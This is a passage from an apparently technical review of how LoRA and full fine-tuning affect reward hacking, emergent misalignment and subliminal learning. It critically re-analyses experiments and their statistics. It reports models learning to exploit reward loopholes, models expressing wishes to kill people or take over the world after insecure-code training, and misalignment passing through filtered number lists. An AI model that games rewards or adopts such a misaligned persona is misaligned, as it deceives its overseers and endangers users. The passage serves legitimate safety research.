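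They also found that Spanish text changed the Spanish part of the network much more than English text did, even without routing those examples. This supports absorption, although the rest of the network received updates of similar size from both languages.

### Two LoRA adapters are hard to keep apart

These language experiments trained whole models from scratch. Ward and colleagues instead added two trainable parts to a frozen model. They tried using LoRA adapters for these parts, but found the unwanted behaviour harder to confine with them than with small extra feed-forward branches.

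Their explanation is that two LoRA adapters on the same matrix contribute to a single update:

ΔW = s(B_D A_D + B_Q A_Q).

If G is the gradient for the whole matrix, B_D receives the gradient sGA_Dᵀ and B_Q receives sGA_Qᵀ. If each adapter were instead an unrestricted matrix, both would receive exactly G from every unlabelled example. D, which is kept, would then learn as much from an unlabelled hack as Q, which is removed. Q could still shrink G by already making the hack likely, but it could not take a larger share of the update.

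Low-rank adapters differ more because A_D and A_Q project the input onto different directions. The starting values of A_D and A_Q therefore affect how well routing can separate two behaviours. Feed-forward branches avoid this dependence because each part has its own hidden neurons.

Ward and colleagues also tested their method without routing. Every answer updated both branches, and they still deleted one branch at the end. The model hacked on about 22% of answers, compared with 1.6% with routing and most answers after ordinary training. Deleting a branch may explain some of the drop from ordinary training, but the learning rate may too, since it was 5 × 10⁻⁴ for ordinary training and 1.67 × 10⁻⁴ for both two-branch versions. The fair test of routing is the comparison between 22% and 1.6%, which is a strong result based on three runs without routing and eight with it.

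The result does not establish absorption. Qwen3-8B learned the hack that the monitor could detect, and other kinds of hack never became common, so Q had few undetected hacks to absorb. In smaller experiments, Ward and colleagues did not find the strong gradient separation that Shilov and colleagues had reported, and they describe their own evidence for absorption as weak.

### Hacks, vampires and a random direction

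A pseudonymous researcher, wassname, tried to route gradients in Qwen3-4B without labelling the model's answers, using one LoRA adapter to deploy and another to discard. The labels came from a direction instead. For about 20 pairs of hacking and honest solutions, wassname recorded the model's activations and averaged the differences:

v_hack = average(h_hack − h_honest).

During training, answers that matched the direction closely enough changed only the discardable adapter. For a placebo, wassname built a second direction in the same way from text about vampires and werewolves. Another control used a random direction. The table shows the fraction of the deployed model's answers that were hacks.

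| Direction used for routing | Inside the adapter subspace? | Deployed hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | Not applicable | 0.323 |
| Hacking versus honest solutions | Yes | 0.000 |
| Vampires versus werewolves | Yes | 0.000 |
| Random | No | 0.094 |

The vampire direction did just as well, and even the random direction removed 71% of the hacking. Without these controls, the result would have looked like a complete success.

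wassname traced the problem to a shortcut in the training. To make Qwen learn the hack sooner, each batch of about 32 answers in the first 30 steps included four hacking answers from another source. There were no honest solutions from that source, so the hacks were mostly off-policy (written by something other than the model in training), while the honest solutions were all Qwen's own. A direction could separate the two groups by detecting unfamiliar text, without any information about cheating.

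This explains why the vampire direction worked, but routing could also reduce hacking by limiting how much the deployed adapter learns. Any direction that sends most answers to the discardable adapter leaves the deployed one close to its starting point. When wassname used the hack direction, the deployed model slowly got better at solving problems, so its adapter did learn something. For the placebo and random directions, the published comparison gives only the hacking rates. Sending the same share of answers to the discardable adapter at random would show how much of the effect comes from reduced training.

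### The missing random direction

Unlike the vampire direction, the random direction had no meaning and lay outside the adapter subspace. As the reach calculation in the previous section showed, a low-rank adapter can barely act along a direction drawn from the whole activation space. Either difference could therefore explain the gap between 0.000 and 0.094.

The missing control is a random direction inside the subspace. For directions that the adapter reads, one can draw a list z of r random numbers and use

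v = Aᵀz / ‖Aᵀz‖.

This direction is a random mixture of A's rows, so it is meaningless but fully within the adapter's reach. If it also reduced hacking to zero, the gap would be due to how much of each direction the adapter can reach. If hacking stayed near 0.094, directions built from contrasts between real texts would seem to share a useful property that random directions lack, such as sensitivity to writing style.

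Chance in the sampling of answers probably doesn't explain the gap, though differences between training runs could contribute to it. Each evaluation used 32 prompts, but the figure of 0.323 is not a whole number of thirty-seconds. It matches 31 hacks in 96 answers, which suggests that the table pools three evaluations. The random direction's rate of 0.094 would then mean 9 hacks in 96 answers. If that rate came from a single evaluation instead, it would mean 3 hacks in 32 answers, and a difference between 0 and 3 hacks would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the true rates were equal.

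### How well the directions identified hacks

wassname then removed the confound by letting Qwen generate all the answers, and tested whether each direction could tell its hacks from its honest attempts. The score was

F = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R),

where P is the share of flagged answers that are hacks and R is the share of hacks that get flagged. This score gives more weight to avoiding false alarms. A direction with P and R both at 0.45 would score 0.45, and more than half of the answers it flagged would not be hacks.

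The table shows scores for directions measured at four places in the model. Qwen wrote the example pairs for the first column of scores, and wassname wrote those for the second. The last column uses a direction fitted to the true labels.

| Where measured | Qwen's own pairs | Hand-written pairs | Vampires | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main activations | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Weight gradients | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
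| Inside the adapter, after A | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Adapter output | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

No direction built without labels reached 0.5. In the weight gradients, the vampire direction scored much higher than the one built from hand-written hacking pairs. wassname had tried several kinds of pairs and kept the best, coding examples, so even these scores may be too high. The ranking in the last row is odd, because a direction fitted to the true labels should not do worse than one fitted without them. The true-label direction may have overfitted its training examples, or the test set may have been too small to rank the methods reliably.

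Low scores matter only if routing needs few false alarms. wassname assumed that it does, mistakenly believing that earlier work had varied only the number of missing labels. Shilov and colleagues report testing a full range of rates for both missing and false labels, though on language removal rather than reward hacking.

### Starting values without routing

The next experiment did not use routing. wassname trained a single adapter in two halves and initialised them from opposite signs of the hacking direction, hoping that hacking would develop mainly in the half that already pointed towards it. After training, wassname reset that half to its starting values, which is the correct way to remove an adapter whose starting product is not zero.

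The trained model hacked at a rate of 0.529, and the reset lowered this to 0.195. The claim that the method suppressed about 63% of hacking is based on this drop. The deployed model solved 17.2% of the problems.

When wassname reversed the signs, giving the deployed half the starting values meant for hacking, the deployed model hacked at a rate of 0.22 and solved 15% of the problems. wassname takes this as some evidence that the sign matters. But if the reversed run also hacked at about 0.529 before the reset, then resetting the supposedly wrong half removed 58% of the hacking, and less than a tenth of the original drop depends on the sign.

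The difference between 0.195 and 0.22 is also far too small for the test to detect. With one answer to each of 32 prompts, the standard error of a rate of 0.195 is

√(0.195 × 0.805 / 32) ≈ 0.07.

The standard error of the difference is about 0.10, four times the difference. The true number of answers may be larger than 32, because 0.195 is not a multiple of 1/32 either. Four answers per prompt would fit that rate, with 25 hacks in 128 answers. If those answers were independent, the standard error would be about 0.05, still twice the difference.

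To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level, each condition would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.195 × 0.805 + 0.22 × 0.78) / 0.025² ≈ 4,100 answers.

Even that would only establish that two particular trained models differ. Showing that the sign caused the difference would also require several training runs per condition.

The 63% reduction shows only that resetting half of this adapter reduced hacking. The drop from 0.529 to 0.195 is about three standard errors, even with only 32 answers, so it is probably real for this model. But resetting half of a trained adapter removes part of everything it learned, including whatever it learned about hacking. A useful comparison would be to start both halves from ordinary random values, train the adapter, and then reset one half. If that also removed about 60% of the hacking, the special starting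 values would have contributed nothing.

Comparisons with wassname's other starting methods are harder to interpret because those runs lasted 40 steps and kept the whole adapter, while the two-half runs lasted 30 steps and discarded half of it. Ten steps can make a large difference in this task. *vGROUT first-hack bootstrap (Qwen3-4B, seed 43)*, wassname's page for a checkpoint made for these experiments, reports almost no deployed hacking after 10 steps and a rate of about 0.84 after 20. That run included hacking examples from another source, so it may have changed unusually fast. The unequal step counts do not affect the 63% figure, which comes from comparing a single trained model before and after the reset.

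The checkpoint is a sensible addition to the design because it lets later runs start from identical weights. wassname made it by merging the first 10 steps of training into the base model, adding only the change from training, BA − B₀A₀, rather than the whole product BA. However, anything the model learned about hacking in those 10 steps is now in the frozen weights, so deleting an adapter cannot remove it.

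### Confining training to trusted directions

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also use directions to prevent reward hacking, but they restrict every update instead of sorting the answers. Their preliminary study, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, was presented at an ICML 2026 workshop. They first compared the main output direction of the update at steps 20 and 80 of training. The average cosine similarity was about 0.8 in a run without hacking. It was about 0.2 lower in a run with hacking, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

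Their method first trains the model briefly on clean examples. A singular value decomposition of the resulting weight change gives the K strongest output directions, which form the columns of U, and their singular values σᵢ. During reinforcement learning, the method replaces each gradient G with

G_trusted = UΛUᵀG, where Λ is diagonal with entries αᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ.

This removes everything outside the K trusted directions and gives the strongest ones the most weight. It restricts what a layer can output but not which inputs can affect that output.

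Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. They compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning, a penalty on large gradients, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours solutions where small weight changes barely increase the loss. The table shows the true reward, measured on problems without the loophole. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

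| Method | Highest true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The model began to exploit the loophole heavily within about 50 steps of ordinary training. It did not do so in 400 steps with one trusted direction, or in the first 200 steps with five or ten.

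The effect on true reward after two epochs is very large. But Deng and colleagues did not test a random subspace of the same size, so the results do not show that the clean directions were responsible. Any restriction this tight could delay the discovery of a loophole. The longest delay came with a single direction, which fits both explanations equally well.

The method can also make the gradient much smaller. In a layer with 2,048 outputs, ten random directions would keep about 0.5% of a typical gradient's squared length. Trusted directions should keep more if they suit the task. However, the weights αᵢ sum to 1, so at K = 10 they shrink the gradient another tenfold on average. Under plain gradient descent, this would act like a much lower learning rate.

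Adam would largely undo the shrinkage, but it would also change the direction. With K = 1 and a trusted direction u, Adam divides each entry by its typical size, so the update follows the signs of u's entries instead of u. For a typical u, the cosine between the two is about 0.8. With more directions, Adam's updates would generally fall outside the trusted subspace.

The restricted models' true rewards were at least as high as those ordinary training reached before it collapsed, which counts against the simplest objection, that the restricted models learned almost nothing. But a model that trained more slowly could also reach those rewards if it learned the mathematics before it found the loophole. Repeating the experiment with random directions, the same weights αᵢ and a matched update size would test this. If the random version also held its true reward near 0.5 for two epochs, the clean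 examples would be unnecessary. If it failed to learn the mathematics or found the loophole much sooner, there would be good reason to think that the trusted directions matter.

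## Emergent misalignment under LoRA and under full fine-tuning

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes the model expressing a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, although its training data contained nothing of the kind. Many tests of interventions against emergent misalignment use LoRA, so it matters how much of the effect LoRA itself causes.

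### The persona hypothesis

The training set consists of 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contains an undisclosed security flaw. The main test has eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to these questions about 20% of the time, but only 6% of the time on a set of 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen in advance. The fine-tuned open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 4.7% of the time.

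*Open problems in emergent misalignment*, by two members of the team, reports that the team trained all its open models with LoRA, and lists full fine-tuning as something to try. One reader replied that rank should make a big difference, because a high-rank adapter could learn the specific habit of writing insecure code, while a low-rank one would more easily learn to do bad things in general.

This prediction assumes that the model already contains a general bad character for training to strengthen. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that it does. Wang and colleagues split GPT-4o's activations into features and looked for those that steer the original model towards misalignment. The most effective one also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreak prompts to play a different character,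 so they called it the "toxic persona" feature.

A model fine-tuned on insecure code can fit the data in at least two ways. It can learn a narrow skill that applies only to code, or it can become more like a persona that would write such code. The hypothesis is that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity for the narrow skill and strengthens the persona instead. If so, whether the misbehaviour spreads beyond code depends on the adapter's implicit bias as well as the data.

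### FAR.AI's test of 18 ranks

Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tested this hypothesis at the research organisation FAR.AI. At very low ranks an adapter should learn too little to change the model's character, and at very high ranks it should learn the narrow skill as full fine-tuning would, so misalignment should peak in between. Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds at each rank. As the rank rose, the loss on unseen insecure code fell steadily. Misalignment rose from a low level to a peak at a rank of about 50 and then fell, as predicted.

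Even at the peak, however, only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making a quick buck. Questions about gender roles and about a difficult husband followed different patterns. Misalignment also remained statistically significant at high ranks. Cundy points out that this should not happen if the adapter's limited capacity were the only cause.

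Two other changes could have produced part of the decline at high ranks. Cundy ran out of memory above rank 192 and switched to a 4-bit version of the model, so the highest ranks also differ in precision. Models that learned the task better also answered more questions with code. The judge often rates such answers as incoherent, which excludes them from the score. Cundy also lacked the memory for full fine-tuning, so this experiment could not compare it with LoRA directly.

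### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same code

Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt made that comparison in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, a general model rather than a coding model, on the same 6,000 insecure examples. As a control, they trained it on safe answers to the same requests. Their adapters covered every linear layer, with rank 32, α = 64 and rsLoRA scaling. After one pass through the data, a judge model scored 800 answers to the eight questions. The table shows results for the instruction-tuned model, as the percentage of all answers that the judge rated both coherent and misaligned.

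| Seed | LoRA, insecure code | LoRA, secure code | Full fine-tuning, insecure code | Full fine-tuning, secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 5.12 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 5.50 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Over seeds 1 to 4, LoRA gave 3.41% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning gave 0.34%. The rate was also higher under LoRA for the version of the model without instruction tuning, at 1.84% against 0.06%. In seed 4, however, the LoRA model gave no more misaligned answers than its control. If each seed counts as one observation, the average gap across all five is 3.4 points with a standard error of 0.9, so the result holds despite seed 4, but a study with a single seed could have found no effect.

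In these runs, LoRA and full fine-tuning used different training programs and different learning rates (10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning). Drake and Eberstadt trained LoRA again with the full fine-tuning program and learning rate. On one seed, LoRA still gave 3.50% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning 0.12%, so the difference in software or learning rate did not cause the gap. LoRA also gave more misaligned answers in a single-seed comparison on the coding model that Cundy used, with 16 in 400 under LoRA and 1 in 160 under full fine-tuning.

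Comparing the two methods at the same learning rate is still unfair, since LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does. Drake and Eberstadt tried full fine-tuning at four learning rates, for one pass each.

| Learning rate, full fine-tuning | Final training loss | Misaligned, of 800 | Misaligned after secure code, of 800 | Coherent prose answers, of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
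| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.159 | 6 | 2 | 196 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.178 | 7 | 1 | 429 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ (main runs) | 0.202 | 1 | 2 | 87 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.277 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

In a single pass every example is new to the model, so a lower final loss means it learned the task better. By this measure the learning rate in the main runs was too high, and the lowest of the four rates tested was best. By the tenfold rule, 10⁻⁶ would also be worth trying. The models from the main runs also answered nearly nine in ten questions with code, which cannot count as misaligned under this scoring.

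The fairest comparison is probably with the full fine-tuning run at 3 × 10⁻⁶, whose loss matches that of LoRA in the shared program. It gave 0.75% misaligned answers, compared with 3.50% for LoRA. Counting only answers in coherent prose, 6 of 196 (3.1%) were misaligned, compared with 6.1% for the seed-0 LoRA model, a difference of only about two standard errors. Full fine-tuning probably causes less emergent misalignment here, but the tenfold gap in the headline figures exaggerates how differently the two models behave when they answer in prose.

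### Two rank curves with different shapes

Drake and Eberstadt also varied the rank and found no peak in misalignment at intermediate ranks. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64.

| | Cundy | Drake and Eberstadt |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| Ranks | 18, from 2 to 512 | 1, 8, 32 and 64 |
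| Seeds per rank | 3 | 1 |
| Highest misalignment | Near rank 50 | Rank 1 |
| Precision | 4-bit above rank 192 | 16-bit throughout |
| Incoherent answers | Left out of the rate | Counted as not misaligned |

Chance could explain part of the disagreement. At rank 32, Drake and Eberstadt's five seeds ranged from 0.12% to 5.50%, so a single seed could have given 1.3% at rank 64 even if rank had no effect. Cundy's rates are so low that a few answers can move the peak.

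The amount of training may explain more. Drake and Eberstadt trained adapters of ranks 1 and 64 at two more learning rates. They had predicted that rank 1 would be worse at every learning rate, but the prediction failed at the lowest, where the rank-1 adapter learned nothing. The table lists all six runs in order of final training loss.

| Rank | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned, % of all answers | Misaligned, % of coherent prose |
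|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.254 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.198 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.179 | 3.8 | 19.6 |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.155 | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| 64 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.145 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.142 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

As the loss falls, misalignment in prose first rises and then falls, which could explain why the two rank curves differ. Cundy's lowest-rank adapters may have trained too little to reach the peak, while Drake and Eberstadt's rank-1 adapter was already close to the peak at 10⁻⁵. The effects of rank and amount of training are hard to separate here because, under rsLoRA with α fixed, the first Adam step changes the output for a training input about eight times as much at rank 64 as at rank 1.

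Every rank-64 run also reached a lower loss than every rank-1 run, so these six runs cannot show whether low rank matters when models have learned the task equally well. Drake and Eberstadt therefore describe the curve as a "dose effect" of rank and learning rate together. Researchers studying subliminal learning have had a similar dispute over rank.

Training loss cannot explain the difference in misalignment between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The main full fine-tuning run ended at a loss of 0.202, and the rank-1 adapter ended at 0.198. But only 1 of the fully fine-tuned model's 87 coherent prose answers (1.1%) was misaligned, compared with 15.8% of the adapter's.

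Schreiber and Goldstein provide evidence about the rising side of the curve. They trained 12 open models on insecure code with rank-32 adapters and tested them at intervals over about 40 steps. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had on average learned 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. They also trained GPT-4o at 3% of the usual learning rate, which reduced its misalignment by 76.5% while keeping 97.7% of its task performance.

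Changing the learning schedule does not always help. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several schedules on one narrow data set and found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. But in the rank-64 runs above, a higher learning rate lowered both the loss and the misalignment.

Model size also matters. Drake and Eberstadt tested the same four ranks on the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, and misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. They used only one learning rate and one seed, so the smaller models might behave differently with others. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment in only 2 of their 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They scored sentences the models completed instead of answers to the eight questions, which may be why their size threshold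 is so far above 32B.

### The same data under other adapter settings

Published studies of emergent misalignment often change several adapter settings at once. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) compares a single rank-1 adapter (α = 256, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵) with rank-32 adapters throughout the model (α = 64, learning rate 10⁻⁵). A difference in their results could come from the rank, the scale, the learning rate or the number of adapted matrices. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses the same rank, α and scaling rule as Drake and Eberstadt but a learning rate ten times higher. In Drake and Eberstadt's rank-64 runs, roughly tripling the learning rate cut misaligned answers from 5.1% to 1.3%.

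Even with the same settings, other models can show no effect. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on insecure code, with one seed each, using rank 32, α = 64, rsLoRA scaling and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. On average the models gave 0.00 misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, so an intervention would have nothing to reduce. The models did show changes on a broader set of tests, including more discriminatory answers.

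One of the eight, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed when trained on any of 13 harmful data sets. Its average misbehaviour across the broader tests rose from 13.5% to 13.7%. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the adapter could not reach the relevant parts of the model, because they had frozen the state-space mechanism that replaces ordinary attention in 48 of its 64 layers. But the adapters changed the feed-forward matrices in all 64 layers, so the model may instead be resistant. Training the frozen mechanism too, or fine-tuning the whole model, would help distinguish these explanations.

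### Update size and the narrow skill

Full fine-tuning might avoid emergent misalignment because its updates are large enough to build a separate skill. To test this, Drake and Eberstadt repeated full fine-tuning on insecure code with an added penalty of λ‖θ − θ₀‖², which keeps the weights θ close to their original values θ₀. If a smaller update forced the model to rely on the persona, misalignment should have risen to roughly LoRA's level.

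| Penalty strength λ | Misaligned answers, % | Insecure code, % | Coherent answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 9.9 | 59 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.75 | 1.1 | 90 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.62 | 0.0 | 99 |
| 10⁻² | 1.12 | 0.0 | 99 |

It did not, which counts against update size as the main explanation. But even the weakest penalty removed nearly nine tenths of the insecure code, and a model that has stopped learning the harmful task is unlikely to become misaligned. The experiment also used only one seed, and it shrank the full fine-tuning update without testing a larger LoRA update.

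There is also little behavioural evidence that full fine-tuning taught the model the narrow skill of writing insecure code. In one run, its rate of insecure code at the end of training was 10.8%, compared with 9.7% for a control model trained on secure code, and partway through training the control's rate was higher. The difference is clearer when three seeds are pooled, with 19.5% of coherent code insecure after training on insecure code and 13.7% in the control. Full fine-tuning may have taught the model mainly to answer with code, and only secondarily to make it insecure.

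### Does LoRA really move towards the persona?

Drake and Eberstadt computed a persona direction from models that LoRA had misaligned, by subtracting the average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. They then calculated the cosine between this direction and the average change that each kind of training made to the activations. The cosine was +0.17 at LoRA rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 under full fine-tuning, so LoRA seemed to move the model towards the persona and full fine-tuning away from it.

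That contrast partly depends on the text used to measure it. The first measurement used the same answers that had defined the direction. A second used 200 answers that the original model had given to twenty other questions, and it gave cosines of −0.03 at rank 1, −0.04 at rank 32, −0.08 at rank 64 and −0.21 under full fine-tuning. The order is the same, but LoRA no longer moves the instruction-tuned model towards the persona.

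A similar doubt applies to the weight updates. LoRA's update on insecure code pointed along the persona direction 3.7 times as strongly as chance would predict, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt had expected the same result for a second persona direction, which they built by prompting the original model to play an evil character, without using any misaligned fine-tuned model. But no update exceeded 1.5 times chance along that direction. The first direction came from LoRA-trained models, so some of its overlap with LoRA's updates may reflect something those models have in common other than misalignment.

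The evidence for the persona itself is stronger. Adding the second direction to the activations of the original instruction-tuned model raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 11.5%, while a random direction of equal length had no effect. But the first direction, added at the same strength, had no effect on that model either. It did have an effect in the base model, where directions from three seeds produced an average of 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

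The hypothesis also requires the persona to help with the training task. When Drake and Eberstadt moved the original model's activations along the first direction, the loss on insecure code fell with a slope of −0.52, compared with close to zero for a random direction. But the slope was −0.37 for secure code, and training on secure code does not make the model misaligned. Most of the benefit may therefore come from something that helps with both kinds of code, such as a change of style.

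### Inoculation prompting needs misalignment to prevent

The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning can determine whether a working intervention appears to work. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and leave it out when they test the model. The instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour in the data, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the instruction. On GPT-4.1, this greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three data sets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

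Tan and colleagues controlled well for the instruction's content. A placebo that closely resembled a successful instruction but did not mention insecure code had no protective effect. In another experiment, they used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompt had told the model to speak Spanish, 75% of its later answers were in English and in capitals, compared with 2% without that instruction. With the instruction, the model learned to write in capitals but not in Spanish, so a general reduction in learning cannot explain this result.

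Drake and Eberstadt applied the same idea to their rank-32 adapters, presenting the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0.0%, and with two more seeds it fell to zero from 5.12% and 5.50%. The narrow behaviour also weakened here, with the insecure share of coherent code falling from 27.8% to 9.7%. To test whether reduced learning explains the drop in misalignment, one could train an ordinary adapter only until it writes insecure code at that lower rate, then compare its misalignment with that of the inoculated adapter. The result may also depend on the test prompt, because Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts still bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models.

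Full fine-tuning on the same data produced 0.12% misaligned answers (one in 800) before any intervention, a rate too low for inoculation to reduce measurably. A team that tested inoculation only with full fine-tuning, or only with LoRA and seed 4, would conclude that it does nothing.

### Bad medical advice and steering that backfires

Full fine-tuning does cause emergent misalignment with different training data. Drake and Eberstadt trained the same model on 7,049 harmful answers to health questions, with good medical advice as the control. The figures below are percentages of misaligned answers from seed 0.

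| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.75 | 0.12 |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1 | 22.1 |
| Good medical advice | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The two columns differ in training method, and the rows differ in data. The columns also differ in learning rate and software, though the shared-program run removed those differences for code. The training method makes a large difference for insecure code but little or none for bad medical advice, where the 3-point gap is smaller than the variation between seeds. LoRA is therefore not a general cause of emergent misalignment, although it may be what lets insecure code produce it in this model.

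Drake and Eberstadt explain this by how close each task is to the persona. Bad medical advice is close enough that learning it misaligns the model under any method, while insecure code is further away and misaligns the model only when the method has limited capacity. Explicit harmfulness does not predict the results. Under full fine-tuning, training on risky financial advice produced 13.9% misaligned answers and training on reckless sports advice 6.4%, although both data sets were independently rated as more explicitly harmful than the medical advice. The more misalignment a data set caused, the more sensitive the loss at the end of training was to the persona direction. This held across all four data sets, an ordering that would occur by chance once in 24 times.

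They then tried to prevent the medical misalignment by subtracting the persona direction from the activations throughout full fine-tuning, but not during the test. The table gives the average percentage of misaligned answers over three seeds.

| Model | No steering | Persona direction subtracted | Random direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2 | 28.4 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 49.7 | 15.5 to 19.4 (range) |

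Steering away from the persona during training made the models worse in every seed. A simple calculation may explain why. Suppose the harmful answers require a value of 3 along the persona direction and the original model has a value of 1. Ordinary training adds 2. If the experimenter subtracts 2 throughout training, training has to add 4 to reach 3. Once the subtraction stops, the model's value is 5. By the same reasoning, adding the direction during training should reduce the trait afterwards, as other researchers have found.

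The random direction reduced misalignment by more than a third in the 32B model, although it had no connection to the target behaviour. The vampire direction in the reward-hacking experiment also worked without such a connection.

When Drake and Eberstadt trained on insecure code with LoRA, blocking the persona direction during training had the opposite effect. It cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.62%, while blocking a random direction cut them only to 4.38%. Two more seeds gave similar results. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the reversal to the data, arguing that the persona is a dispensable shortcut for insecure code but part of the solution for bad medical advice.

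That comparison does not isolate the data, because the training method and the intervention also changed. Blocking sets the activation along the direction to zero however large it was, so training cannot lower the loss by making it larger. When a fixed amount is subtracted instead, the model can learn to add it back. This difference alone could reverse the result. A cleaner test would use the bad medical advice data, which misaligns the model under both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Blocking and subtracting the direction under each training method would show whether the reversal comes from the adapter or from the way the direction is removed. If the result did not reverse between any of these four runs, the data would be the likely cause.

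## Subliminal learning: a claimed LoRA artifact and its retest

A language model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output seems unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In June 2026, one team concluded that LoRA causes it. A second team has since produced the effect without LoRA, and traced much of the first team's evidence to a small data set and the use of a single learning rate for every LoRA rank.

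### How numbers can carry a preference

In the standard experiment, a teacher and a student start as copies of the same model. The teacher gets a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) saying that it loves owls. It then continues short lists of random numbers, and a filter discards every answer that contains anything other than numbers. The student trains on the remaining answers without seeing the system prompt. Afterwards, it names the owl as its favourite animal more often than before.

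The effect matters for safety because developers often train models on text that other models wrote and rely on filters to keep bad behaviour out of it. Cloud and others also passed broad misalignment from teacher to student through lists of numbers, even after removing numbers with bad associations such as 666. Language models asked to find the hidden traits in the data could not do so reliably. Transfer through numbers works mainly when teacher and student share a base model. This suggests the signal consists of statistical quirks of that model, which a filter that looks for meaning would miss.

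Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a system prompt of this kind shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction. When they removed that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference from them. Adding the direction in place of the system prompt was enough to transfer the preference. On this account, the student mainly has to learn a constant shift, which even a very low-rank adapter can approximate. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer in any of the three models they tried it on.

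### The case that LoRA causes it

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested how subliminal learning depends on LoRA rank. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained each student on 10,000 examples for three passes, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. They then asked each student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each, and repeated most experiments with six separately generated data sets.

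Transfer rose and then fell as LoRA rank increased. When the teacher model preferred cats, its students named cats in 9.5% of answers before training, and in 10.7% at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256 after training. Full fine-tuning produced no effect. Gemma 3-4B also showed subliminal learning, but Llama 3.1-8B showed almost none. The rank with the most transfer differed between animals, and for eagles it was 128.

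The system prompt mattered at least as much as the rank. Qwen's default prompt is "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Nief and colleagues replaced the names with those of other chatbots and their makers, or left the prompt empty. The table shows the percentage of the time that students of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves. Before training, it was 8.9%.

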